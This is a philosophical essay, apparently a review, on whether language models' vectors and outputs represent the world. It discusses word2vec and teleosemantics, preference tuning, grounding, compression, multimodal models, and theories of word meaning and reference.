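The argument so far has relied on a general description of the training task, but Fintan Mallory works out what the representations of one algorithm, word2vec, are about. Word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, turns each word into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. In the abstract of a talk at Umeå University, Mallory describes it as the starting point for applying teleosemantics to language models, because it has no fine-tuning and none of the attention mechanisms of later networks.

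In the version called skip-gram, the network receives a word and has to predict the words around it. *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* (2019) gives the example of "cat" in a sentence that also contains "red" and "chasing". Training should make these words more likely, given "cat", than words picked at random, such as "democracy". Each word w has an input vector v_w, which becomes its embedding, and each context word c has an output vector v′_c. *Exploring phrase-compositionality in skip-gram models* (2016) writes the probability of finding c near w as:

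P(c | w) = exp(v′_c · v_w) / Σᵢ exp(v′ᵢ · v_w)

The dot product v′_c · v_w multiplies the two vectors' matching numbers and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point in similar directions. The sum at the bottom runs over the whole vocabulary, which would take too long to compute at every step. In practice the program compares the real context word with K randomly sampled words, and adjusts the vectors to increase:

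log σ(v′_c · v_w) + Σᵢ log σ(−v′ᵢ · v_w), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose the dot product of "cat" with "chasing" is 2, its dot product with "democracy" is −1, and "democracy" is the only sampled word. The total is log 0.88 + log 0.73, or about −0.44, and the best possible total is 0. To improve it, gradient descent adds 0.12 times the vector for "chasing" to the vector for "cat" and subtracts 0.27 times the vector for "democracy", both scaled down by the size of the training step. Every change to the vector for "cat" moves it in this way toward the vectors of words that occurred nearby and away from those of words the program happened to sample.

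Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a theory like Millikan's to this process. The natural candidate for the consumer is the output layer, which takes the vector for "cat" and computes a probability for each context word. The producer is then whatever supplies that vector, which is the input layer with its trained weights. When the output layer succeeded in the past, it did so because the vector led it to give high probabilities to the words that actually appeared near "cat". Explaining this success requires mentioning words and their contexts, but not cats.

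Mallory accordingly argues that the descriptive contents of embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear. We can state such facts fairly precisely using a result that Grindrod cites from Levy and Goldberg, who showed that skip-gram in effect approximates a table of how strongly words are associated. The strength of association is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance. If "cat" and "chasing" occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, it is log 8, or about 2.1. A vector could misrepresent on this account. If "cat" happened to appear next to "democracy" in a few training sentences, its vector might put the association too high for English in general. That would be an error only if the content concerns English in general and not just the training text, and a theory that explains content by past successes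 does not obviously settle which it concerns.

Mallory also classifies embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, like the hen's food call. The vector for "cat" describes the word's contexts and presumably also directs the output layer to favor certain words. No separate step combines the description with a goal.

Finally, Mallory argues that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation. A representation is iconic in this sense if it belongs to a system in which particular changes to the representation correspond to particular changes in what it represents. The bee dance is one such system. Word vectors have a similar regularity, in that the step from "man" to "woman" has roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), one of the original word2vec papers, reports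 that this linear structure makes precise analogies possible.

The probability formula lets us describe the step from "king" to "queen" as a difference in the contexts where the two words appear, so it need not represent a difference between kings and queens. The log odds of finding "her" rather than "his" near a word w are (v′_her − v′_his) · v_w. Adding a step d to the word's vector changes the log odds by (v′_her − v′_his) · d, whichever word we start from. If that amount is 2, the odds of "her" against "his" are multiplied by about 7.4, for "man" and "king" alike. The same change to two vectors therefore corresponds to the same change in the two words' contexts, as the iconic reading requires.

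This does not show that the network uses the relation between "king" and "queen". Skip-gram computes dot products between input and output vectors, and it was researchers who subtracted one input vector from another. In *Representation in LLMs*, a post about a different paper, Mallory says that a system of vectors can mirror the structure of something else, but the relations between the vectors represent relations between things only if some operation in the network uses them. By that standard, the analogies may show that word2vec's vectors form an orderly system without showing that the network represents the analogies.

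Researchers adopted word2vec vectors because they worked well in translation, sentiment analysis and many other tasks, and the systems that perform these tasks are also consumers of the vectors. If people kept making such vectors partly because of these uses, the vectors may have acquired functions that the prediction task did not give them. Whether they did depends partly on how much designers' intentions matter to the functions of artifacts, a debate that Mallory's talk abstract also mentions.

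Grindrod stresses the continuity between word2vec and today's language models. These models are transformers, which start from word vectors and repeatedly replace each one with a weighted mixture of the vectors around it, so a word's context still enters only as other words. But a word2vec vector is the same every time the word occurs. It could represent a standing fact about the word "wet", but not anything about last Tuesday. U's activation varies from one diary entry to the next, so it might represent something about the particular day. Mallory's analysis makes it plausible that U would represent how the current entry is likely to end, but can't establish this because it covers only fixed vectors.

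### From co-occurrence to opinion

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends the view to post-training. It notes that claims about networks' internal "world models" often rest on a teleosemantic account of representation, and argues that current language models have serious and neglected difficulty meeting that account's requirement of a history of selection. In models that have only been pre-trained, activations and the features researchers find in them represent co-occurrence statistics, as on Mallory's account. Fine-tuning then redirects them toward people's beliefs, as expressed in text and in annotations of the models' outputs.

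Suppose, for example, that developers fine-tune the diary network into a chatbot that answers questions about past weather. Raters approve or reject its answers, and they form their beliefs by reading the diary. On the 60 days when the diary is wrong, the raters will reward the wrong answer. A chatbot that tracked the diary would get full marks, while one that tracked the rain perfectly would lose marks on those days. Given what the rater believes, whether it rained makes no further difference to the reward. This is the same pattern as in pre-training, with the rater's belief in place of the word.

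Others make the point more generally. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply the training data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that a model's selection history is connected to the world only through human raters. Cojocariu adds that teleosemantics became credible by explaining creatures that had to find food and escape danger, and that it loses its explanatory force when applied to systems that training selects for linguistic adequacy.

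Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, because they think that selection for accurate answers makes success depend on the facts. Whether they are right depends largely on how closely raters' judgments follow the facts, which is an empirical question. The case for functions about text and opinion only is also weaker for some kinds of feedback than for others. If a developer rewards a model for writing a program that passes its tests, the reward depends on what happens when the program runs and not on anyone's opinion, although people chose the tests.

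Even where this view fits best, it allows for functions that involve the world outside the text, because people's beliefs are part of that world. A state with the function of matching raters' beliefs would be mistaken whenever it got those beliefs wrong. It would not, however, have the function of being present only when, for example, it was raining. If a model confidently repeated a popular error, its belief-matching state would not be false, because people do believe the error.

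*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* goes on to argue that a system can have cognitive competence relevant to the world, at least in the case of understanding, without states directed at the world. By contrast, Butlin argued in 2021 that understanding a language requires concepts that refer to the same things as its words, so a model that cannot represent rashes cannot understand "I have a rash". The two arguments share a premise about what language models represent but differ on what understanding requires. Someone who finds it obvious that current models understand at least some of what they read could therefore reject either the shared premise, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do for many models, or Butlin's requirement.

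### Right answers about the world

Anyone who holds that language models represent only text and opinion has to explain how they answer many questions about the world correctly. GPT-3 already got 64.3% of the questions right on TriviaQA without a passage to consult. Butlin considers the question of who was King of England immediately before John. A model might answer "Richard I" because it represents that John succeeded Richard, or because it represents that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. Likely word sequences correlate with the facts, so the second explanation is enough to account for the correct answer.

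A similar explanation may account for structural correspondences between a network and the world. If the way people write about the world reflects how its parts are related, a network that captures the relations between words will also mirror some relations between things. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) accepts that such a correspondence is not enough for content about the world, though it defends the possibility that language models have such content.

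Butlin prefers the explanation in terms of text because we can expect GPT-3 to reproduce common misconceptions. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a network that represented both the facts and what people tend to write would also reproduce misconceptions in pre-training, where the loss rewards predicting what people wrote. Invented facts and references aren't decisive either. The paper on inferentialism counts them as consistent with its view that language models don't represent the world, but people, who do represent the world, also make things up when they need to say something plausible.

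The view has more difficulty with questions whose answers nobody has written down. A model may correctly add two large numbers that have never appeared together in any text, so it can't be relying on a common sentence that gives their sum. A defender could say that the model represents how a competent writer would continue the text, which covers sentences that nobody has written yet. But a writer who is competent at addition gets the sum right. The more the view has to idealize the writers whose text the model predicts, the less difference there is between representing what they would write and representing what is true. The experiments on networks that learn only from the moves of board games raise the same problem, because the state of the board determines which moves a competent player could make next.

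## The case that training yields functions to track the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have inner states about rain, dogs and uranium, even if the models have only processed text. They first circulated *The Vector Grounding Problem* in April 2023 and published the final version in February 2026. Like Butlin, they hold that content depends on selected functions, and they agree that predicting the next token looks like a task about text. But they think training can give a network's states functions that go beyond this task. They leave open whether language models understand anything or have minds.

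### Referential grounding and its two conditions

The paper adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to networks, which compute with vectors instead of symbols. Researchers have used the word "grounding" for several different things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five of them:

- Referential grounding connects a representation with what it represents. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both connect with the city in this way.
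- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word with sensory and motor states, such as "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking.
- Relational grounding connects a word with other words, such as "bachelor" with "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is what speakers do to make sure that they mean the same thing by their words.
- Epistemic grounding connects words with stored information, as when the medical program MYCIN looked up a patient's symptoms in a collection of rules.

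They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations with further representations. For example, Harnad wanted to ground symbols in sensory states, but that doesn't explain how a sensory state comes to be about a football. Words like "and" may be an exception, since their meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts the vector version of the problem but gives the relations between words a larger role. On this view, if a model's states refer to anything, they do so because people's practice of referring to things has left traces in how words relate to one another, and training has turned those traces into stable numerical relations.

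According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state is referentially grounded if it meets two conditions:

1. Information: the state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain.
2. History: evolution, learning or training selected the state for carrying that information.

Some neurons in the visual cortex meet both conditions. They respond to edges in a scene, other parts of the brain use their signals, and evolution favored them for detecting edges. When people look at Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which they see a triangle that has no outline, these neurons may fire where there is no edge and so misrepresent the scene.

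A language model meets the information condition fairly easily. People write about the world they perceive and act in, so their writing carries information about it. Even word order does, since people tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". The model gets this information through other people, as most people do with information about enriched uranium. But carrying information about the world isn't enough to represent it, because smoke carries information about fire without representing it.

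The harder question is whether training selects any states for carrying such information. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish between proximate and ultimate functions. A model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and whether it succeeds depends only on the text. An ultimate function is something broader that the model is supposed to achieve by predicting tokens, such as describing something accurately. A telegraph operator's immediate task, for example, is to tap out dots and dashes, but the operator may be doing so to report where a ship is sinking. The operator can tap out the message correctly and still report the wrong location. If training gives a model ultimate functions of this kind, its states can be wrong about the world as well as the text.

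### Judges who rank answers by accuracy

Their main argument concerns preference tuning. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts a language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Judges compare two answers to a prompt x and choose a winner, y_w, and a loser, y_l. The loss for the pair is:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

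- π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the model, from before this stage of training, gives to the same answer. Each ratio therefore measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability.
- β is a positive number that the developers choose. With a higher β, smaller changes are enough to make the loss low, so the model stays closer to the frozen copy.
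- σ is the same function as in word2vec, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the prompt is "Did it rain on Tuesday?" and it did rain. The frozen copy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.6. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If training changes the model's probabilities to 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No", the ratios become 2 and 0.5. With β at 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.41.

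Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank answers only by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. In each pair, the judges prefer the more accurate answer.
2. DPO therefore changes the weights in ways that make accurate answers more likely.
3. Some inner states help the model to give accurate answers because they carry information about the relevant facts, and training selects them for this reason.
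4. A state's function is the effect for which training selected it, so these states have the function of carrying information about the facts.

The conclusion does not require the model to be very reliable. A model that sometimes makes things up can still have states whose function is to track the world, just as sperm have the function of fertilizing eggs even though most of them never do.

This argument depends on how the judges' labels relate to the facts, because truth plays no part in the later steps. The DPO formula contains the probabilities of two answers and a label marking one as the winner, and it would work the same way if the judges preferred the longer answer. Suppose the questions concern the 1,000 days in the weather diary, and the judges spent all of those days outdoors. A model that tracked the rain could give the preferred answer every time, whereas one that tracked the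 reporter's closing word would give the wrong answer on 60 days. For raters who knew the weather only from the diary, the model that tracked the closing word did better. The argument is therefore strongest where the judges have their own access to the facts, and Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict it to subjects on which preference tuning has emphasized accuracy.

They add that other standards in preference tuning also involve the world. An answer is helpful only if it actually helps someone achieve a goal, and harmless only if it has no bad consequences. Even instruction tuning may involve the world, because success often depends on facts outside the text. These cases are less clear, however. For example, a cake recipe is helpful only if the cake rises, but a judge comparing two recipes has usually not baked either of them.

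### Whether fine-tuning is too marginal

Grindrod responds to this argument by objecting that fine-tuning is too marginal to give a model's states content. Grindrod points out that people ask whether language models mean anything because the models perform so well, and that this performance comes mainly from pre-training. Fine-tuning methods had also existed for quite some time.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they never meant preference tuning to explain why the models are impressive. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive output without them. Preference tuning could add little to a model's abilities and still change what counts as success for its inner states. They accept that two models with identical weights could therefore differ in content if only one had gone through preference tuning.

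This seems to answer Grindrod's objection, because selection can give something a function without having produced it. Feathers probably existed before they helped any animal fly, but selection later gave them functions in flight.

Suppose pre-training has already produced unit U, and preference tuning leaves it almost unchanged. U might have survived preference tuning without being any use in it, because a network's weights stay the same unless training changes them, and DPO discourages large changes whatever the weights do. Feathers, by contrast, have to grow again in every generation, so there must be some explanation of why birds still have them. To show that U had acquired a new function, we would need evidence that training would have weakened U, or its effect on the answers, if U had not carried information about the rain. Researchers could test this by training one copy of the model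 with judges who saw the weather and another with judges who read the diary. If U and its connections came out the same in both, preference tuning probably didn't select U for tracking rain.

### Tracking the world as a means of prediction

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes give states functions that involve the world. The basic idea, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) put it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, is that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict words. Some understanding of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook, so training on such books would select for the ability to track features of the world. Goldstein and Levinstein are replying to the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which cannot represent the world because they learn only to predict words.

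A selected function can be a means to something else, as pumping blood is a means of keeping an animal alive. It is less clear what a model has to track to predict a textbook. A chemistry book from the 1770s might explain burning as the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. To predict its text, a model would have to track the phlogiston theory rather than the facts about burning. In a good modern textbook the theory and the facts largely agree, so predicting the text well does not show which of them the model tracks.

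Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a more general reason to expect models to track the world, which is that doing so saves space. There are vastly more descriptions of states of affairs than states of affairs. Suppose there are 2,000 descriptions of the weather, half saying that it is raining and half that it is dry, and 50 things a writer might mention next, such as umbrellas or dust. A model that memorized how likely each of the 50 things was after each description would have to store 2,000 × 50 = 100,000 numbers. It could instead store which kind of weather each description reports (2,000 numbers) and how likely each thing is in each kind of weather (2 × 50 = 100 numbers), for a total of 2,100 numbers, about 48 times fewer.

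More generally, with n descriptions, k states of the world and m possible continuations, memorizing takes nm numbers, while going through the hidden state takes n + km. As m grows, the ratio of the first to the second approaches n/k, which is 1,000 in this example. A network with a limited number of weights should therefore tend to develop states that stand for the weather rather than for each description.

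They support this with a result by Delétang and colleagues, who showed that minimizing the prediction loss is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text. An ideal code needs −log₂ p bits for a token the model gives probability p, so a lower loss means a shorter file. For the diary's 1,000 closing words, registering the rain would shorten the code from about 881 bits to about 319. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when a structured process has generated the data, the most efficient compression follows the causal structure of that process.

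This is a good reason to expect a network to use one state for many descriptions of rain, but it doesn't quite show that the state tracks rain. Sorting the 2,000 descriptions by meaning saves just as much space if some of them are false. The reporter is also part of the process that produced the diary. To encode the closing words in fewer than 319 bits, a network would have to detect signs that the reporter was about to write the wrong word. Training also doesn't always find the most compact solution. Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence that networks sometimes rely on thousands of narrow rules where a few general principles would do.

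More favorable evidence comes from a 2024 study in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from an artificial process with hidden states. At each step, the process emitted a token with probabilities that depended on its current hidden state, and the network received only the tokens. The network's activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far, in the geometric arrangement that the theory of optimal prediction implies. The activations also carried information about later tokens beyond what was necessary to predict the next one. So a network can learn about the hidden causes of a sequence from the sequence alone, at least when those causes follow simple fixed rules.

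Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a sufficiently capable model could form hypotheses about what produced its text, much as scientists do about things too small to see. They apply this to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment, in which a very intelligent octopus listens in on messages between two islands. One islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller think the octopus could not know what the messages are about. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on whether it could represent the catapult, partly because it is unclear whether any process like selection led it to track catapults. Their caution seems right, because if the argument from prediction works, it works most directly for things that recur in the training text, like rain. Content about a new invention would have to derive from more general abilities, as the function of a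 chameleon's new color derives from the mechanism in its skin.

Even if training does favor tracking the rain as a means of predicting words, theories of content differ on whether U represents the rain. In the argument from preference tuning, the model predicts tokens in order to describe the world accurately. Here the model tracks the world in order to predict tokens, so "ultimate" is a slightly misleading name for the function. Neander's theory bases content on what a state responds to, as with the frog, so the rain remains a candidate for what U represents, while Millikan's theory still favors the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière's history condition, that training must select a state for the information it carries, is closer to Neander's theory in this respect. Someone who holds Millikan's theory could accept everything they say about economy and still deny that pre-training gives U content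 about rain.

### Learning from a prompt, and the limits of the argument

Pre-trained models can also learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, without changing their weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this as a loop inside a loop. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights on many kinds of text, which in effect contain many tasks. In the inner loop, the trained model infers the current task from the prompt. Experiments by von Oswald and colleagues suggest that transformers can carry out something like gradient descent while processing a prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if the examples define a task about the world, this processing may select activations that serve that task.

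Their example is an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 color words paired with three-number codes that specify colors on a screen. Goldstein and Levinstein report that GPT-3 could use examples of reds to predict the codes for blues. This is impressive for a model that had only processed text, but it's doubtful that the result reveals a new source of functions. The examples in the prompt guide the activations, but nothing scores the model's answer about a new color or keeps the activations for later use if the answer is right. So any function these activations have probably comes from the weights, as with the model's other activations.

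Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their claim about pre-training to limited domains. It is most plausible for board games, where fixed rules connect the legal moves with the position. A network trained only on Othello moves has developed states that encode the board and affect its predictions. Most text has few such rules. They expect a general language model to acquire content in this way only on subjects where predicting text gives the right kind of feedback, but apart from games and similar cases, they don't say which subjects those are. Weather reports might qualify if they follow the weather closely enough, but the argument includes no standard for how closely they must follow it.

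### Images and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model doesn't need a camera or a robot body to connect with the world, since a model that takes in only text can acquire the right functions through preference tuning. They also hold that having a camera or a body is not enough. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, has one network for images and another for captions, and training makes the vectors of matching images and captions more similar than those of mismatched ones. They doubt that this gives CLIP's states any function beyond matching images with captions. Other models, such as Flamingo and LLaVA, connect an image network to a language model whose weights stay frozen. The language model keeps whatever content it already had, but gains no new referential grounding from the image network.

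Their doubt about CLIP is hard to reconcile with their argument about pre-training. When someone photographs a dog and writes a caption, the dog is a cause of both the picture and the words. Tracking dogs should therefore be an efficient way to match pictures with captions, just as tracking the weather should be an efficient way to predict text. If this efficiency can give a text predictor functions that involve the world, it isn't obvious why it couldn't do the same for CLIP. And if we can explain CLIP's success without mentioning dogs, perhaps we can explain a text predictor's success without mentioning the weather.

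Coelho Mollo and Millière's verdict on robots depends on what the training responds to. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into simple steps, and a robot carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the model's states gain no new functions from them. But developers train models such as RT-2 further to turn images and instructions into robot actions. This training selects some of the models' inner states for helping to choose actions that change the world in a certain way. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting cases are now models of this kind, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series.

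This comes closer to the frog, whose visual states helped it only when it caught something. But it matters whether the training depends on the outcome of the robot's actions. If a model learns by imitating recorded movements, its loss depends on how closely its predicted movement matches the recorded one, not on whether the robot picked up the cup. The success of the original movement may explain why someone included it in the training data, but then the world affects training only through people's choices, as it does with text. A robot that tries to pick up cups and learns from whether it succeeds is a much better case for functions that involve the world.

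### Contents that may not match human concepts

The same post asks which part of a system has content when a language model works with external memory, tools and code. It might be the model, a planning component, or the whole system over time. Coelho Mollo and Millière think different components may acquire content through different histories.

They also suggest that a model's contents may not correspond to human concepts, even though people wrote its training text. Its training differs greatly from human evolution and learning, so it may track features that matter for prediction or reward but that we have no word for. U, for instance, might track a kind of weather that includes steady rain and thick fog but not a brief shower at night. U could still be false, but the absence of rain alone would not make it so. A researcher who used a probe to look for rain would find U fairly accurate, but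 would count it as wrong on some days when it was performing its function.

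## The case that networks inherit functions from human language

The arguments so far concern functions that might come from what training rewards. But the words in the training text had functions before any network processed them. Millikan holds that the word "wet" and the sentence "It rained on Tuesday" have functions much as hearts do, because people kept using them for their effects. If a network's outputs belong to the same family of words and sentences, those outputs might have the same functions, whatever the network's training rewarded.

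### Why people keep reusing words

On Millikan's account, a word or sentence form survives because using it serves both speakers and hearers often enough. For example, someone says "There's ice on the step", and the hearer believes it and walks carefully. Both then have reason to go on speaking and responding in this way. Millikan calls the effect that keeps both sides doing so the "stabilizing function". The function of the indicative form, which people use to state things, is to give hearers true beliefs. If indicative sentences were mostly false, hearers would stop believing them, and speakers would have little reason to use them. The function of the imperative form is to get hearers to comply.

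The sounds a language uses for a given meaning are partly an accident. English speakers say "rain" because earlier speakers did, and "pluie" would have worked just as well. For Millikan, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent in this way.

Unlike a heart, a sentence represents something, because it performs its function through a mapping. Rules map different sentences to different states of affairs, just as different bee dances correspond to different places. The state of affairs a sentence maps to is its truth condition.

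A speaker's purpose can differ from the function of the sentence. A liar who says the step is clear wants the hearer to believe something false, but the sentence's function is still to produce a true belief.

### Whether a model's words are copies

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan defines copying without mentioning anyone's intentions. Put simply, B is a copy of A in some respect if:

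1. A and B are alike in that respect; and
2. if A had been different in that respect, within some range, B would have been different in the same way as a result.

Things belong to the same family if they got their shared features through repeated copying from the same originals. A member has the function of producing an effect if earlier members' success in producing it helps explain why this member exists.

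Suppose an ant crawling on a beach happens to trace the word "wet". Its track fails the second condition because the ant would have taken the same path if English had used another word. The diary network meets the condition because it would have learned to output "damp" if the reporter had always written "damp". The reporter wrote "wet" because that word had long helped English speakers inform one another, so the word's past success also helps explain the network's output.

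Grindrod uses a similar test to argue that language models' outputs are meaningful. The test is whether a word's stabilizing function helps explain why the word appeared on a particular occasion. Grindrod thinks large models pass because pre-training makes them sensitive to the factors that lead people to use a word. A bigram model, which chooses each word using only the word before it, supposedly fails because its statistics are too shallow.

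On Millikan's conditions, however, a bigram model's individual words are copies too, because if people had used different words, the model would have done so as well. But it doesn't copy the forms of whole sentences. After "The keys to the cabinet", it predicts the next word from "cabinet" alone, so it would tend to continue with "is". If it produces a long grammatical sentence, this is largely luck, as with the ant. A large model's sentences have the forms they do because people's sentences have those forms. So the two models differ in the kind of way Grindrod wants, but more in their sentences than in their words.

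### Grindrod on language and names

Grindrod denies that pre-training gives a model's inner states content about the world, but argues that this leaves open whether its outputs have meaning. Models use language so well that we wonder whether they mean anything, and theories of linguistic meaning are about what it takes to use a language. Linguistic meaning also depends on an existing system, so someone who learns a word can rely on the meaning other people have given it, whereas a theory of mental content has to explain how some states have content without relying on existing meanings.

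One objection is that word meanings depend on speakers' intentions, so explaining them would again require mental content. Grindrod replies, following Emma Borg, that people may need intentions to establish a convention without needing them each time they follow it.

Grindrod also applies Gareth Evans's account of names, in which each name has a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Evans divides the people who use a name into producers and consumers, terms that Millikan uses for mechanisms. Producers can recognize the bearer and add information from their own dealings with it. Consumers depend on what others have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we still refer to Aristotle when we use it.

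According to Grindrod, language models are only ever consumers. They can answer questions about the bearers of names, and rephrase or expand their answers. Even early pre-trained models such as BERT and GPT-2 had some success at classifying names, a task that involves identifying the person, location and organization in a sentence such as "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS". Evans thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in the community's practice of using the name, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

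If a model has stored information about Aristotle, some of its inner states would seem to be about Aristotle, but Grindrod denies that pre-training provides this kind of content. Grindrod could say that the stored information is only about how people use the name "Aristotle". Grindrod considers the objection that models store only the probabilities of words, and replies that those probabilities may depend on facts about meaning that the model has extracted. But then the model needs inner states that track meanings, even if none of them track Aristotle himself. Millikan's account avoids this difficulty because it depends on where the words came from and requires little of whatever produces them.

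### Whether words need a speaker's intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a history of use is not enough to determine what a word means. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that this is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If that judgment is correct, her intention helped determine what "bat" meant in her sentence.

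They then argue more generally that any series of sounds could mean different things in different possible languages, so a speaker's intention has to settle which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" could be about a car in British English but about footwear in Canadian English. The intention need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she said "bat".

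Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models can't have even these implicit intentions. A model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or sports, and it is trained only to predict tokens. Networks of the same design can process protein data, and nothing in the vectors indicates which kind of data they encode. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's outputs have only "ersatz" meaning. Readers interpret the text by pretending a competent speaker produced it, and they can still learn from it.

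The point about vectors is weaker than it looks, because the vector for "bat" is the same in every passage only when it enters a transformer. In later layers, the activations differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket. Describing a system's small parts also probably doesn't rule out intentions. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea responds to an argument of this kind by pointing out that a description of neurons firing doesn't mention intentions either, but people have them.

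Millikan's conditions also suggest how a model's words could have definite meanings without intentions. English has two families of words spelled "bat". Asked whether any mammals can fly, a model might answer that a bat can. If English speakers had called the animal a "flitter" and used "bat" only for the sports equipment, the model would have answered that a flitter can. This suggests that the "bat" in its actual answer is a copy of the animal's name, whereas Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is no fact about what the word means there. They may be right about some outputs, since this test might give no result if a model produced "A bat is stuck in the window" without any context.

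They also describe a community that produces exactly the same text as ours, but in English\*, which has the same grammar as English and very different meanings. A model trained on this text would plausibly end up with the same weights and give the same outputs. They conclude that models are sensitive only to properties of the text that go along with people being able to understand it, not to whether people could understand the models' outputs.

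This seems right, but a photocopier would also produce the same copies from pages in English\*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies keep the meaning of the original. So a process can pass on meaning without being sensitive to it. Their better point is that a photocopier leaves the text intact. A language model produces new sentences, many of which no one has ever meant. To explain how these have truth conditions, Millikan has to rely on the rules that relate words and sentence forms to the world, as she does for a bee dance that no bee has performed before.

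### Whether names refer through chains of use or designers' intentions

Saul Kripke proposed that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of communication. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and so on. Each person who learns the name must intend to use it for the same bearer. Kripke says that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark, he isn't continuing the chain.

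Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, illustrates the theory with a woman called Martha, who first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. When Martha repeats this, she is talking about Obama, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false. Koch argues that language models can join such chains of use without having intentions. People need an intention to make their use of a name continue the earlier ones, because they can choose to use the name for something else. Models don't need one, because developers build them to use words as the training text does.

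In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green doubts that models use words just as people do and proposes a simpler account. Someone can utter a Swahili sentence with some sensitivity to its grammar but without knowing what it means, and the words still have their usual meaning. Green thinks models do at least this much. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that models can continue people's use of a name by a very different mechanism, and adds that even Green's minimal kind of speech requires an intention to produce a sentence of the language.

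Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, rejects the chains altogether. Wheeler thinks training uses people's posts only as data about sequences of words, much as a researcher could count how often "and" occurs in Kant's books without taking up anything Kant meant. But Wheeler thinks a model's outputs can be true or false, because its designers intended it to give true answers and succeeded. Similarly, a thermostat that has no intentions can display a truth, such as "The temperature is 70.3 F". Wheeler calls giving true answers the model's proper function, in Millikan's sense. Wheeler also agrees with Koch that the model's training on human writing matters, and says that an exact duplicate that arose by accident would not be providing truths.

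Part of Wheeler's evidence is what ChatGPT wrote about how it works. This evidence is weak, and not all of it supports Wheeler, since in one answer in the essay's appendix ChatGPT describes the network's weights as a replacement for Kripke's chain. The comparison between training and counting is also doubtful. Unlike counting uses of "and", training on a name leads to new uses of the word, and these seem to meet Millikan's conditions for copying.

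The two views can give different results. Wheeler suggests that a model treats names rather like descriptions. Suppose almost everything people have written about a composer called Adler is actually true of his pupil Brandt. A model trained on this text outputs "Adler wrote the Fourth Quartet", but Brandt wrote it. On Koch's view, the sentence is about Adler and false. If the name worked like a description, the sentence would seem to be about Brandt and therefore true. Martha's case supports Koch's view here.

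But a chain of use explains only what a name refers to, not why a sentence containing it is supposed to be true. "Adler" refers to the same person in a question, a joke or a lie. To explain why a model's statements are supposed to be true, we need something more, such as the function of the indicative form or the designers' intentions. It is less clear that designers' intentions could give functions to a network's inner parts. The thermostat's designers chose a sensor because it responds to temperature, whereas no developer chose unit U because it responds to rain.

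### The argument from testimony

Coelho Mollo and Millière give an argument directly about inner states. Most people have never been in contact with enriched uranium and depend on what others have said and written for what they think about it, but their thoughts are still about uranium. People learn about democracy and universities largely in this way too. On this view, a language model trained on human writing also receives such information from people and passes it on. Its dependence on people explains how its states could be about uranium, and is no reason to deny that they are.

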